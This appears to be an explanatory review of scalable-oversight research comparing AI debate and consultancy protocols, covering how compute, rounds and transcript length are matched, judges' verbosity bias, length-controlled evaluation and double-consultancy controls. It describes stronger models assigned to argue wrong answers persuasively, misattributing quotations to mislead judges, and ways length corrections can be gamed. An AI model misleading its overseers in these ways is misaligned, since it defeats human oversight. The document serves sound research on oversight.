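# Equal compute, turns and argument length in comparisons of AI oversight protocols

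## Debate, consultancy and the resources they use

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, uses stronger and possibly untrustworthy AI models to decide whether an answer is right. In debate, two speakers argue before the judge, usually for opposing answers. In consultancy, a single speaker argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. Researchers rank these protocols mainly by judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge gets right. With twice as many speakers, a debate may also use more model calls, cost more and give the judge more to read than a consultancy, depending on the settings. If debate scores higher, the cause may be the arguing between speakers or the extra resources, and only a carefully designed experiment can separate their effects.

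### Why the judge needs help

Developers train current AI models partly on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. The method depends on raters who can tell good answers from bad ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) lists tasks where this is hard: checking a graduate-level physics solution takes expertise, judging a literature review takes a lot of time, and finding a race condition in a program (a bug that appears only when operations run in a particular order) takes careful reasoning. Raters who cannot tell true from false will reward whatever sounds true, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns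 that training then produces models that merely sound truthful. Using another model as the rater does not remove the difficulty. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes human labels as expensive and machine labels as brittle.

Research on ways around this is called scalable oversight. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as one method in 2018. They conjectured that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who would never have found the flaw in an argument can still recognise it once an opponent points it out.

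Testing the idea requires questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. Experimenters commonly create them by hiding a text from the judge. In the setup described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the speakers have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge must answer a comprehension question about it without having read it. Researchers call this information asymmetry. The stories come from QuALITY, a public set of hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues used only its science fiction, because nobody can work out invented events from general knowledge.

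Judges and speakers can also differ in ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added questions in mathematics, coding and logic, where everyone sees the same material but the speakers are stronger large language models (LLMs) than the judge. That judge can ignore the speakers and try to solve the problem alone, whereas a judge who has never seen the story depends on them, and every extra sentence of argument may reveal more of it. The amount of text therefore matters especially in hidden-story experiments.

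### One question under three procedures

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reprints a debate about what Paul, a character in a story, is doing in Tangier. Paul and the narrator turn out to be visitors from other planets, and they ask each other what brings them to Earth. Paul is "Researching for one of our meat trusts", whose customers like human flesh. The narrator is "Scouting the place for thrill tourists" who enjoy watching wars. The judge has to decide whether Paul is on a business trip to find a source of protein, which is the correct answer, or to scout locations for thrill-seeking tourists.

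An unaided judge gets only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge, and Kenton and colleagues call it question answering without the article. In Paul's case, the judge has to guess, and if anything would associate Tangier with tourists. The condition shows how well a judge does without help, and whether a model judge knows the story from its training. Both teams also test a model judge that reads the whole text, as a rough upper bound on what a protocol could achieve.

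In consultancy, the judge hears from one speaker, who has read the story. Michael and colleagues introduced the protocol in its assigned form, in which the experimenter tells the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time that answer is wrong. A consultant who has to defend the tourists can quote the line about thrill tourists word for word and present it as Paul's. In Khan and colleagues' set-up, a program marks a quotation as verified if its words occur in the story, but does not check who is speaking. The judge can ask who said the line, but the consultant can reply with another line that fits its case, and the judge has to decide after a fixed number of rounds.

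Michael and colleagues made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time to model a worst case of RLHF, in which the rater has a single expert and cannot trust it. The assignment also puts consultancy on the same footing as debate, since a judge who always believes the consultant will be right exactly half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. If it picks the right answer on 85% of questions, a judge who always believes it will also score 85%. Accuracies from the assigned and open forms therefore should not be compared directly. Both forms are obvious baselines for debate because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

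In debate, a second speaker argues for the other answer. In Khan and colleagues' version, both debaters write at the same time, and each sees only the earlier rounds. Their instructions tell them to make a case in round one, attack the opponent's in round two and defend their own in round three. In the Tangier debate, each debater opened with a line that supported its answer. The debater for the protein answer then objected that the narrator is the one who talks about thrill tourists, and the other debater flatly denied it. Neither quoted the sentence that settles the matter, in which Paul frowns at the talk of tourists and complains about the waste of good meat. The human judge could not work out which character had said which line, and chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence. Khan and colleagues blame a poor choice of quotations, but they add that the short word limit ruled out quoting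 the whole exchange. The exchange is about ninety words long, and the standard target for a debater's speech in their experiments was a hundred.

In some variants of debate, the debaters speak one after the other, so the second can answer the first within the same round. In interactive debate, the judge can comment between rounds. In Elasky and colleagues' version, a proposer gives an answer and a critic is free to agree with it.

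### Counting the resources

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. The stories in Michael and colleagues' experiment averaged 27,700 characters, or 6,300 tokens, so a token was a little over four characters. Inference compute is the computation used to run models, as opposed to training them, and people measure it in model calls, tokens, arithmetic operations or money. Two protocols can be close on one of these measures and far apart on another. An AI debater in a hidden-story experiment reads thousands of tokens of story to write a couple of hundred tokens of argument, and it rereads the story for every speech unless the system stores its earlier reading. Two more debater calls can therefore add a good deal of computation but very little for the judge to read. Models also use tokens to reason privately before they speak. Khan and colleagues and Kenton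 and colleagues both gave their speakers a section for this, which the judge never saw.

Six resources can differ between one protocol and another:

- The number of speakers, which is one in consultancy and two in debate.
- The number of rounds. A round is one cycle in which every speaker, and in some protocols the judge, contributes once.
- The length of a speech, meaning one text by one speaker in one round. Michael and colleagues allowed a debater 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotation.
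- The length of the transcript, meaning all the text the judge reads before the verdict, apart from the question and the answers.
- The number of candidates per speech. In best-of-N a speaker drafts N versions and a scoring model keeps the one it rates most persuasive, so a single visible speech may stand for sixteen drafts.
- The judge's effort. For a person that is mostly minutes. For a model it is tokens of reasoning, or repeated verdicts, as when Khan and colleagues had model judges assess every debate twice with the answers swapped.

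Even for a single item on this list, researchers need to specify what they are equalising, because methods with the same limit can use different amounts. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), which compares ways of getting models to answer reasoning questions, caps each method at 960 generated tokens per question, whether the method makes one call or seven. It calls this a ceiling rather than a budget because the methods use different amounts of it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) equalises the number of thinking tokens requested, on the grounds that the counts reported afterwards are unreliable.

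In their experiments with model judges, Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues ran consultancy twice per question, once for each answer, and averaged the results. The two runs together contain as many speeches as one debate with the same number of rounds, but anyone using consultancy in practice would run it only once.

### Why everything cannot be equal at once

A debate and a consultancy can be matched on any two of number of rounds, speech length and total words of argument, but not on all three. In a debate of *R* rounds with speeches of *w* words, each of the two speakers delivers *R* speeches, so the transcript holds 2*Rw* words of argument. A consultancy has only one speaker, so the same rounds and speech length produce *Rw* words. A consultancy of *R′* rounds with speeches of *w′* words matches the debate's total only if *R′w′* = 2*Rw*, which requires more rounds, longer speeches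 or both. The judge's questions can also lengthen the transcript. If the judge writes *q* words after every round except the last, the consultancy transcript grows by (*R′* − 1)*q* words, while a debate with a silent judge gains none.

With three rounds and 150-word speeches as the starting point, the choices look like this:

| Design | Rounds | Speeches | Words per speech | Words of argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
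| Debate | 3 | 6 | 150 | 900 |
| Consultancy with doubled speeches | 3 | 3 | 300 | 900 |
| Consultancy with doubled rounds | 6 | 6 | 150 | 900 |
| Consultancy with a shorter transcript | 3 | 3 | 150 | 450 |

Michael and colleagues allowed their consultant 1,500 characters of argument and 500 characters of quotation per round, and each of the two debaters half as much, so both protocols had the same total limits per round. The judge decided when to stop, so the limits were not matched for whole sessions. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three and allowed the consultant 300 words per round and each debater 150, which gives the 900 words shown in the table for both protocols.

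Speech length still differs in this design. A consultant with 300 words could quote the entire exchange between Paul and the narrator and still have room to argue. A debate also has six speeches to a consultancy's three, so a model has to read the story more times. A 900-word debate gives each answer 450 words of advocacy, whereas a 900-word consultancy uses all 900 to argue for one answer.

Doubling the consultancy's rounds from three to six gives it as many speeches as the debate and keeps each speech at 150 words. It also raises the judge's chances to ask questions between rounds from two to five. No opponent contradicts the consultant, so questions are the judge's main defence, and adding more changes an important part of the protocol. The extra questions also take more of the judge's time. None of the studies by Michael et al., Khan et al. and Kenton et al. doubled the rounds.

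Kenton and colleagues' prompts limited both consultants and debaters to 150 words per speech over three rounds, so the judge could get 900 words of argument in a debate and 450 in a consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues' judge likewise read four speeches in a two-round debate and two in an ordinary consultancy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also run both protocols for three rounds. Debate speeches are about 200 words in the first and limited to 100 in the second. Using the same number of rounds and the same word limit is the simplest design to run, but the judge of a debate may see twice as much text. If the judge cannot see the story being debated, that can mean twice as much evidence.

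Adding a second consultant would also bring the transcript up to 2*Rw* words, by changing the number of speakers rather than the number of rounds or the length of each speech. In this control, called double consultancy, the judge reads two speakers who argue without seeing or answering each other.

### Does opposition help, and is debate worth its price?

The purpose of an experiment determines which inequalities between debate and consultancy are acceptable. Comparisons of the two protocols serve two purposes, which are easily confused. An experimenter may want to know whether the judge benefits from opposition itself, that is, from having someone who knows the story try to expose the speaker's false or misleading claims. Or the experimenter may want to know which protocol makes better use of a given budget.

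Michael and colleagues chose consultancy as their baseline to see what an adversarial expert contributes, and they doubled the consultant's limits so that transcript length would not confound the comparison. If a judge does better after reading a 900-word debate about a story than after reading a 450-word consultancy, the opponent's objections may have helped, or the judge may just have seen more of the story. Khan and colleagues had this worry partway through their trials with human judges, and began giving consultants twice as many words as each debater to rule out longer transcripts as the reason for debate's advantage.

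A matched comparison holds a named resource equal across protocols, which controls for one confound at a time. Elasky and colleagues' main baseline keeps the proposer and removes the critic, so any difference must be due to the critic, including its computation. They added a double-consultancy check that matches the computation spent on generating answers. Arnesen and colleagues use double consultancy to measure refutation in particular. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol that keeps the multi-turn exchange between experts but has them look for the truth together instead of opposing each other. The same problem arises in related work where several models confer on an answer without a weaker judge. The full title of *PACE* (2026) raises the question of whether the explanation is more agents, more samples or more thinking.

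Someone choosing a protocol for use, by contrast, wants as many correct verdicts as possible from a limited budget of money and judge time. For them, the second speaker's text and the extra words, rounds and calls are part of debate. The comparison is fair if it includes the cost of these extras and lets consultancy spend the same amount in whatever way works best, such as on longer speeches, more drafts or a second verdict. Cutting debate down to the length of a consultancy would misrepresent the protocol they are considering.

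Michael and colleagues also wanted to know what debate can do within the time and attention a judge really has, so they took a little off the judge's score for each additional round. They point out that an endless debate would reveal the whole story and so remove the knowledge gap between judge and speakers. At 500 characters of quotation per round, revealing an average story would take at least 56 rounds.

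Some resources are hard to classify as either confounds or components, because debaters cannot oppose each other without them. A debate needs a second speaker. If the debaters write simultaneously, it also needs a second round, since neither has read the other's argument in the first. A simultaneous debate with only one round differs little from double consultancy except in its instructions. An experimenter who cuts rounds to keep the transcripts equal may therefore remove the refutation that the experiment was meant to test.

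Testing whether opposition helps the judge and deciding which protocol to pay for can lead to opposite verdicts on debate. Suppose that with equal transcripts the judge reaches 80% accuracy in debate and 75% in consultancy, but that consultancy reaches 82% when it also gets the money the second debater would have cost. Opposition helps in this case, but debate is the worse use of the money. Now suppose instead that debate's lead disappears when the experimenter gives the consultancy judge every passage the debaters quoted. Opposition then adds nothing beyond the evidence it brings out. Debate might still be worth paying for, because outside the laboratory nobody would supply those passages, and a consultant has no reason to mention evidence against the answer it is defending.

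## How much text the judge reads

A long argument can sway a judge because it contains more evidence or merely because it is long. Researchers call the second effect verbosity bias. Khan and colleagues suspected it while tuning their debaters. When they let a model revise its speeches after criticism, it won more debates, but the revised speeches were often much longer, so they could not tell whether the judge was responding to better arguments or to the extra length.

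Khan and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 to write speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words. The six combinations of model and speech length competed in a tournament over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Khan and colleagues rated persuasiveness on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%. Ratings were higher when the models were told to write longer speeches.

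They interpret this as a preference for length itself, but the tournament cannot separate the effect of length from that of content. A debater with 300 words can quote far more of the hidden story than one with 100, and a judge who has never seen the story has good reason to value the quotations. Elo ratings count wins for right and wrong answers alike, so a rise in ratings does not show that the judge made more mistakes.

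### Length bias in newer judges

GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and judges have changed since then. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. No judge had a correlation above 0.011 between its verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

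Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used a more controlled test. He built 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so that a fair judge should call a tie. His score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. All five of his judges also appear in the larger study, and the two measures give very different pictures of them:

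| Judge | Correlation of length and verdict, Norman and colleagues | Preference for the padded answer, Soumik |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

This is probably because the MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length, and quality usually decides the verdict. Padding makes a difference when the answers are otherwise similar. *AudioJudge* (2025) tests models that judge spoken responses, and its results fit this explanation. Every model preferred the longer of two responses rated equally good. The overall ranking of the systems being judged hardly changed, partly because such ties made up only about a fifth of the data.

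Some models favor concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models, which score answers during training, on grade-school mathematics problems with concise and verbose solutions. Four of them picked the correct solution more often when it was the concise one. One of these four picked it 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose. The fifth, based on the older DeBERTa model, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was verbose and 50% when it was concise.

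Longer arguments can also be harder to judge, even if length doesn't make the judge prefer them. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models rank the arguments in online debates and compared their rankings with one calculated from a formal theory of argumentation. With plain instructions, the models did best on the shortest quarter of the arguments. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect.

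Length bias therefore depends on the judge, and an experimenter cannot assume that it has gone away or that it favours long speeches. Norman and colleagues warn against calling it solved, since they used a single set of judging instructions and switched off the models' reasoning. The bias is also most likely to show in debates, because two copies of the same model often argue about equally well and a judge without access to the story has few ways to check what they say. An experimenter can repeat Soumik's test on debates by padding one side's speeches and counting how many verdicts change.

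### What the bias does to each protocol

In a debate, a judge who likes long speeches favours whichever debater writes more. Giving both debaters the same length limit removes most of that advantage. A consultancy has no second speaker to compare against, so a judge with this bias believes the consultant more often.

In the assigned form of consultancy, believing the consultant more often need not change accuracy at all. Let *t* be the share of cases in which the judge believes a consultant who is arguing for the right answer, and *f* the share in which the judge believes one who is arguing for the wrong answer. Since each case makes up half of the total,

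accuracy = ½*t* + ½(1 − *f*) = ½ + ½(*t* − *f*).

If longer speeches make right and wrong consultants more believable by the same amount, *t* and *f* rise together and accuracy stays the same. Longer speeches raise accuracy only if they help the judge tell right consultants from wrong ones, and they lower it if dishonest consultants benefit more from the extra length. In open consultancy, the same increase in believability would raise accuracy, because the consultant usually picks the right answer.

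Khan and colleagues wanted equal word limits for the two debaters, so that neither could win on length, and equal total word counts for the two protocols, so that neither protocol's judge got more information than the other's.

### Equal transcripts

The main experiment used questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, but fewer than half of those given 45 seconds had. GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and consultants, using best-of-N with sixteen drafts per speech. The 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for unaided people. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% without help.

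By the formula above, consultancy's 54% means the model judge believed an honest consultant only 8 percentage points more often than a dishonest one. For human judges, the gap was 56 points. Debate's advantage with human judges was statistically significant both when they read a finished transcript and when they could question the speakers.

Models do not count words reliably, so to keep transcripts under the 900-word ceiling Khan and colleagues set a target in the prompt and accepted only drafts within a range:

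| Speaker | Target | Shortest accepted | Longest accepted | Most words in three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each debater | 100 | 70 | 150 | 450 |
| Consultant | 200 | 140 | 300 | 900 |

They enforced the range by rejection sampling, which means generating extra drafts and discarding those that break a rule. The program requested three candidates for every draft it needed, so a speech chosen from sixteen drafts began with 48 candidates. It discarded any candidate that was too short, too long or incorrectly formatted. If fewer than sixteen survived, it filled the gaps with rejected candidates and cut the overlong ones to the limit. When a cut fell inside a quotation, the program closed the quotation marks so that it could still check the remaining words against the story. It also added a note that the speech had been truncated. The scoring model then chose the most persuasive draft.

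The order of these steps prevents the scoring model from choosing a 400-word speech, but it can still choose a 150-word draft over a 70-word one. One debater could write more than twice as much as the other without breaking the limit. GPT-4-Turbo stayed close to its target of 100 words, whereas Claude 2.1 sometimes exceeded a target by 70 words. If the speakers hit their targets exactly, a debate and a consultancy would each contain 600 words, well below the ceiling.

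In some versions of the experiment, a critic model suggested improvements to each speech. When the critic offered five points, the debaters tried to include them all and ignored the word limit, so Khan and colleagues restricted it to two.

### Short and long speeches with human judges

Khan and colleagues enforced no limits until late November 2023, when they introduced these during a series of smaller trials with human judges. After the fourth trial they asked the judges for their opinions, and 16 of the 21 replied. Just over half said that longer debate speeches were easier to judge, and most of the others saw no difference.

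Experiment 5 tested speech length, with 578 verdicts on 32 questions. Every speech had 80 to 110 words in the short condition and 300 to 350 in the long one, so a three-round debate had 480 to 660 words or 1,800 to 2,100. Across all the trials with GPT-4 debaters, human accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92%, so tripling the length of the speeches made at most a modest difference to people judging debates.

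Experiment 6, a week later, was the first in which consultants had twice as many words as each debater. The judges gave 318 verdicts on 16 questions, and debate still did better than consultancy.

That result shows that longer transcripts do not fully explain debate's lead, but it does not show how much they contributed in Experiment 5. Comparing debate's lead in Experiments 5 and 6 would not measure this reliably. The two experiments used different questions, because a person cannot judge the same story afresh, and 16 questions is a small sample. Khan and colleagues also changed the debaters' instructions and added critiques between the two, and any of these changes could make the lead grow or shrink. The main experiment, which used the same limits on 47 questions, and the comparison within Experiment 6 provide better evidence.

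Doubling the consultant's word limit was meant to help consultancy, but it may not have. The extra words give the judge more of the story but also give a dishonest consultant more room to build a case, so consultancy does not necessarily perform best at 900 words.

### Equal speeches

Kenton and colleagues instead gave every speaker the same limit of 150 words per speech, so a debate could reach 900 words and a consultancy only 450. They set the limit in the prompt and don't describe any rejection sampling, so the actual transcripts could run longer. A model that exceeds the limit, as Claude 2.1 did, would do so twice as often in a debate because it has twice as many speeches.

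Their much broader study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about five million model calls. In three tasks, a text was hidden from the judge. In five, the judge saw everything, and the questions tested mathematics, logic, science or general knowledge. The remaining task combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the speakers, and four models, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, acted as judges.

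Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but it did not always beat a judge working alone. On the hidden-text tasks, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, though all of them did better still when they could read the text themselves. On the tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro and made Gemini 1.5 Pro worse.

The extra 450 words may explain some of debate's lead over consultancy, most likely on the hidden-text tasks, but several of Kenton and colleagues' other results suggest that they are not the main cause. Debate also won on tasks where the judge could already see all the material, so the extra text could not have helped by revealing more of a hidden source. An opponent's speeches can still supply useful reasoning on those tasks, but supplying it is much of what debate is supposed to do.

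They also cut both protocols from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on accuracy. A one-round debate has at most 300 words, fewer than the 450 of a three-round consultancy. If debate is about as accurate with one round as with three, it should still be more accurate than consultancy even when it is shorter. This argument is indirect, because a sample of this size could miss a change of a few points, and cutting rounds removes replies and questions as well as words. Elasky and colleagues likewise found, in code and logic, that removing the rebuttal speeches from a debate made no measurable difference to the judge.

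The strongest evidence that more text doesn't by itself make judges more accurate comes from the open versions of the protocols, in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, argued for the answer the model itself would have given. That answer was correct on 88% of the hidden-text questions. On those questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate, though they read half as much text. They mostly believed the consultant, which was usually right, but when it was wrong, judges did much better with debate. Letting the speaker choose its answer affected the ranking more than an extra 450 words did.

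The two studies also make up for each other's weaknesses. Debate beat assigned consultancy both with equal transcripts and with equal speeches, at least in experiments with hidden texts and model judges, so a critic would need a different explanation for each result.

### What equal length leaves unequal

Two 900-word transcripts can give a judge very different amounts of usable information. In a consultancy, the judge reads arguments for only one answer, and a dishonest consultant may never mention the evidence that would expose it. Khan and colleagues reviewed the transcripts behind every wrong human verdict in their main experiment. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. A longer transcript would not have solved that problem, because the consultant chose what to include.

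In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often it left out a line from the story that would have settled the question. It also commonly repeated a quotation from an earlier round. Repeating a passage uses up words without telling the judge anything new about the story, as does quoting the same lines as the opponent. For hidden-text experiments, it would be useful to report the number of different words quoted from the source alongside the length of the transcript.

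The limits in the earlier human study by Michael et al. counted quotation separately from argument. Khan et al.'s limit applied to the whole speech, so a debater could fill most of it with quotations or use hardly any. Their stronger debaters used longer quotations and more quotations that matched the story word for word. Of the human judges who gave feedback, 81% said they mostly relied on quotations.

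Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotations by running both protocols in three forms, in which speakers could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was speaker and judge throughout. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone, which made it easier for a speaker with the wrong answer to make things up. They concluded that letting speakers write in their own words helps the one with the wrong answer. They still kept the combined form as the normal one for their experiments, because people find it more natural to read.

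A word of quotation therefore helps this judge more than a word of argument, but a limit on total words counts them equally. The test does not show how much of the gain came from removing misleading argument, because speakers who can only quote may also fit more quotations into a speech, giving the judge more evidence. An experimenter could separate the two effects by fixing the number of quoted words and then adding or removing the argument around them.

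Kenton and colleagues took the result as a sign that checked quotations contributed more to accuracy than argument did, and they pointed out that overseers of very capable AI may have no such checking tool. In earlier experiments, debate's advantage weakened once the judge could see the passage. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of debate's success there came from finding evidence rather than from better checking of claims. Comparing debates and consultancies of equal length cannot settle this, because they may still quote different parts of the story.

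### Correcting for length afterwards

An experimenter can let models write freely and estimate the effect of length afterwards, instead of limiting length in advance. The best-known method comes from the evaluation of chatbots. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that length could easily distort the results. The baseline model won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when asked to be concise.

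Their correction fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form,

log-odds of winning = *quality* + *φ* · tanh(*length difference* / *s*) + *instruction*.

The first term represents how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the last represents how their relative performance varies with the instruction. In the middle term, *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences, *φ* measures how strongly length affects the judge, and the tanh function makes the effect level off when the difference is large. After fitting the terms, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and calculate how often the model would win. The baseline's range of win rates shrank from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

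The length correction can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. A simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9% by attributing the losses to shortness, and adding a penalty on large length effects lowered it to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected score still varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

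A deeper objection is that length and content are hard to separate. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare answers with versions that repeated the same text three times. The repeated versions lost more often than they won. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues concluded that long answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, a correction that removes the effect of length also removes credit for useful content. Hu and colleagues instead compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length, which avoids estimating what a longer or shorter answer would have scored.

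Within a single debate the correction is fairly easy to defend. An experimenter can estimate how much the longer side benefits and calculate the verdict for two speeches of equal length. Comparing two protocols is harder. The corresponding model is

log-odds of a right verdict = *a* + *bD* + *cL*,

where *D* is 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy, and *L* is the number of words in the transcript. The aim is to find *b*, the effect of debate apart from its length. But suppose that every debate has 900 words and every consultancy 450, as under Kenton and colleagues' nominal limits. Then *L* = 450 + 450*D*, and the model becomes

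log-odds = (*a* + 450*c*) + (*b* + 450*c*)*D*.

The data determine only the sum *b* + 450*c*. The results would be the same if debate had a large effect and length had none, or the reverse. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises the same problem for AlpacaEval, where the length correction is reliable only if every model has produced both long and short answers. Real transcripts vary a little in length, which provides some information for separating the two effects. However, that variation is not random, since a speaker may write more on questions where the story contains more to quote.

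Even a perfect correction for text length would help only someone who wants to isolate the effect of opposition, because anyone choosing a protocol to use would get the extra text along with the extra speaker.

Hard limits can cut off an argument or force a speaker to leave out a quotation, but they let an experimenter choose the lengths. The most informative design would run each protocol at several lengths on the same questions, for example with 450 and 900 words of argument. This would compare debate and consultancy at equal totals and show how much each gains from the additional words. But a three-round debate of 450 words would leave only 75 words for each speech, too few to quote the whole exchange between Paul and the narrator in Tangier.

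## The second speaker and the extra computation it brings

A debate has two models arguing and a consultancy has one, even when both are the same length. In a hidden-story experiment, the second debater reads the whole story again and looks for evidence for the other answer. On a programming problem, it may write its own program or check the one already written. This extra work could help the judge even if the debaters never replied to each other.

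Double consultancy tests whether debate helps the judge because of the extra speeches rather than the speakers' replies to each other. The judge reads as many speeches as in a debate, but neither speaker sees the other's. If the judge does as well as with a debate, the replies don't explain the benefit.

### Arguments for both answers, without replies

Arnesen and colleagues introduced the control in a study of whether training models to debate makes the judge more accurate. They trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, one to win debates and the other to win consultancies. For the judge, they trained GPT-4-Turbo on human judges' verdicts, partly because the ordinary version agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. Debates had two rounds, and the judge could not see the story.

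They also tried ensembled consultancy, in which the judge separately assesses a consultant arguing for each answer, and the experimenter averages the judge's probabilities before picking a winner. Suppose the judge gives an honest consultant an 80% chance of being right and a dishonest one 60%. In ordinary consultancy, the judge believes both and is right half the time. Averaging gives the correct answer a probability of 60%, the mean of 80% and 40%, so the verdict is right. This corrects for an overly trusting judge as long as honest consultants are a little more convincing than dishonest ones.

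On 433 questions, judge accuracy came out as follows:

| Protocol | Speeches per question | How the judge reads them | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 2 | One side only | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 4 | Each side separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 4 | Both sides together | 75% |
| Debate | 4 | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Double consultancy closes seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. Four of those points appear when the judge gets a case for each answer, and the other three when the judge can compare the cases side by side. The first step also doubles the number of speeches and verdicts, so the four-point gain doesn't isolate the value of hearing the other side. Giving one consultant four speeches would be a closer match, but it might not have helped much here, because 98% of the quoted material in the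 fully trained consultant's second speech had already appeared in the first.

The last two points may not be due to the exchange either, because the speakers in double consultancy had trained for a different task. Debate training nearly doubled the number of words a speaker quoted from the story, while consultancy training cut it by 70%, although that drop was barely significant. The judge of a double consultancy therefore probably saw less of the story than the judge of a debate.

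Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for one-round debates, which differed from double consultancy only in how the speakers had trained. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. From halfway through training, it was more accurate with every saved version of the debate model than with any version of the consultancy model, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultancy version. Training against an opponent can therefore improve the speeches even when no opponent answers them. An experimenter would have to test the debate-trained models in double consultancy to measure the effect of the replies alone.

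Debate's small lead over double consultancy came mostly from hard questions, defined as those the debate model got wrong before its self-play training. On these, the judge was right 65.7% of the time with debate and 62.0% with double consultancy. On easy questions, the figures were 82.5% and 82.2%.

The control also matters for the claim that debate will keep working as models improve. Researchers often support this claim by showing that judges are more accurate when the debaters are more skilful. Preliminary one-round experiments at New York University showed this pattern across sixteen debaters of different skill, but double consultancy produced an almost identical pattern, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.38). Rising accuracy is therefore evidence for debate in particular only if accuracy does not also rise in the baseline. In the later two-round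 study, training the debaters raised judge accuracy by four points, while training had no clear effect in any form of consultancy.

### Two answers to the same problem

In *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks* (February 2026), Elasky and Nakasako studied tasks with nothing hidden from the judge. They used BigCodeBench+, a repaired set of Python programming tasks with automatic tests, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids. GPT-5-mini argued with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and Qwen3-8B argued with Qwen3-4B as the judge. The speakers wrote their own answers instead of defending ones they were assigned, so with two proposers both could be right or both wrong, and the judge ruled on each answer.

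The experiment had seven formats. In three, the judge assessed one proposer's answer either on its own, with the proposer's speeches defending it, or with a debate between the proposer and a critic. In three more, the judge assessed two proposers' answers either on their own, with each proposer's separate defence, or with a debate between the two proposers. In the seventh, the judge solved the problem alone.

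With two proposers, debate and consultancy each use two answers and four speeches, so the consultancy is a double-consultancy control with the same number of calls. With one proposer, debate also uses the critic's calls. Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with the matching consultancy in 16 conditions, varying the models, the task, the number of proposers and the number of drafts per speech. Debate did worse in 11, tied in 4 and did better in 1, where the speakers picked the best of four drafts. In the two-proposer format, where the calls were equal, debate significantly lowered the judge's accuracy in six of eight comparisons and made no difference in the other two.

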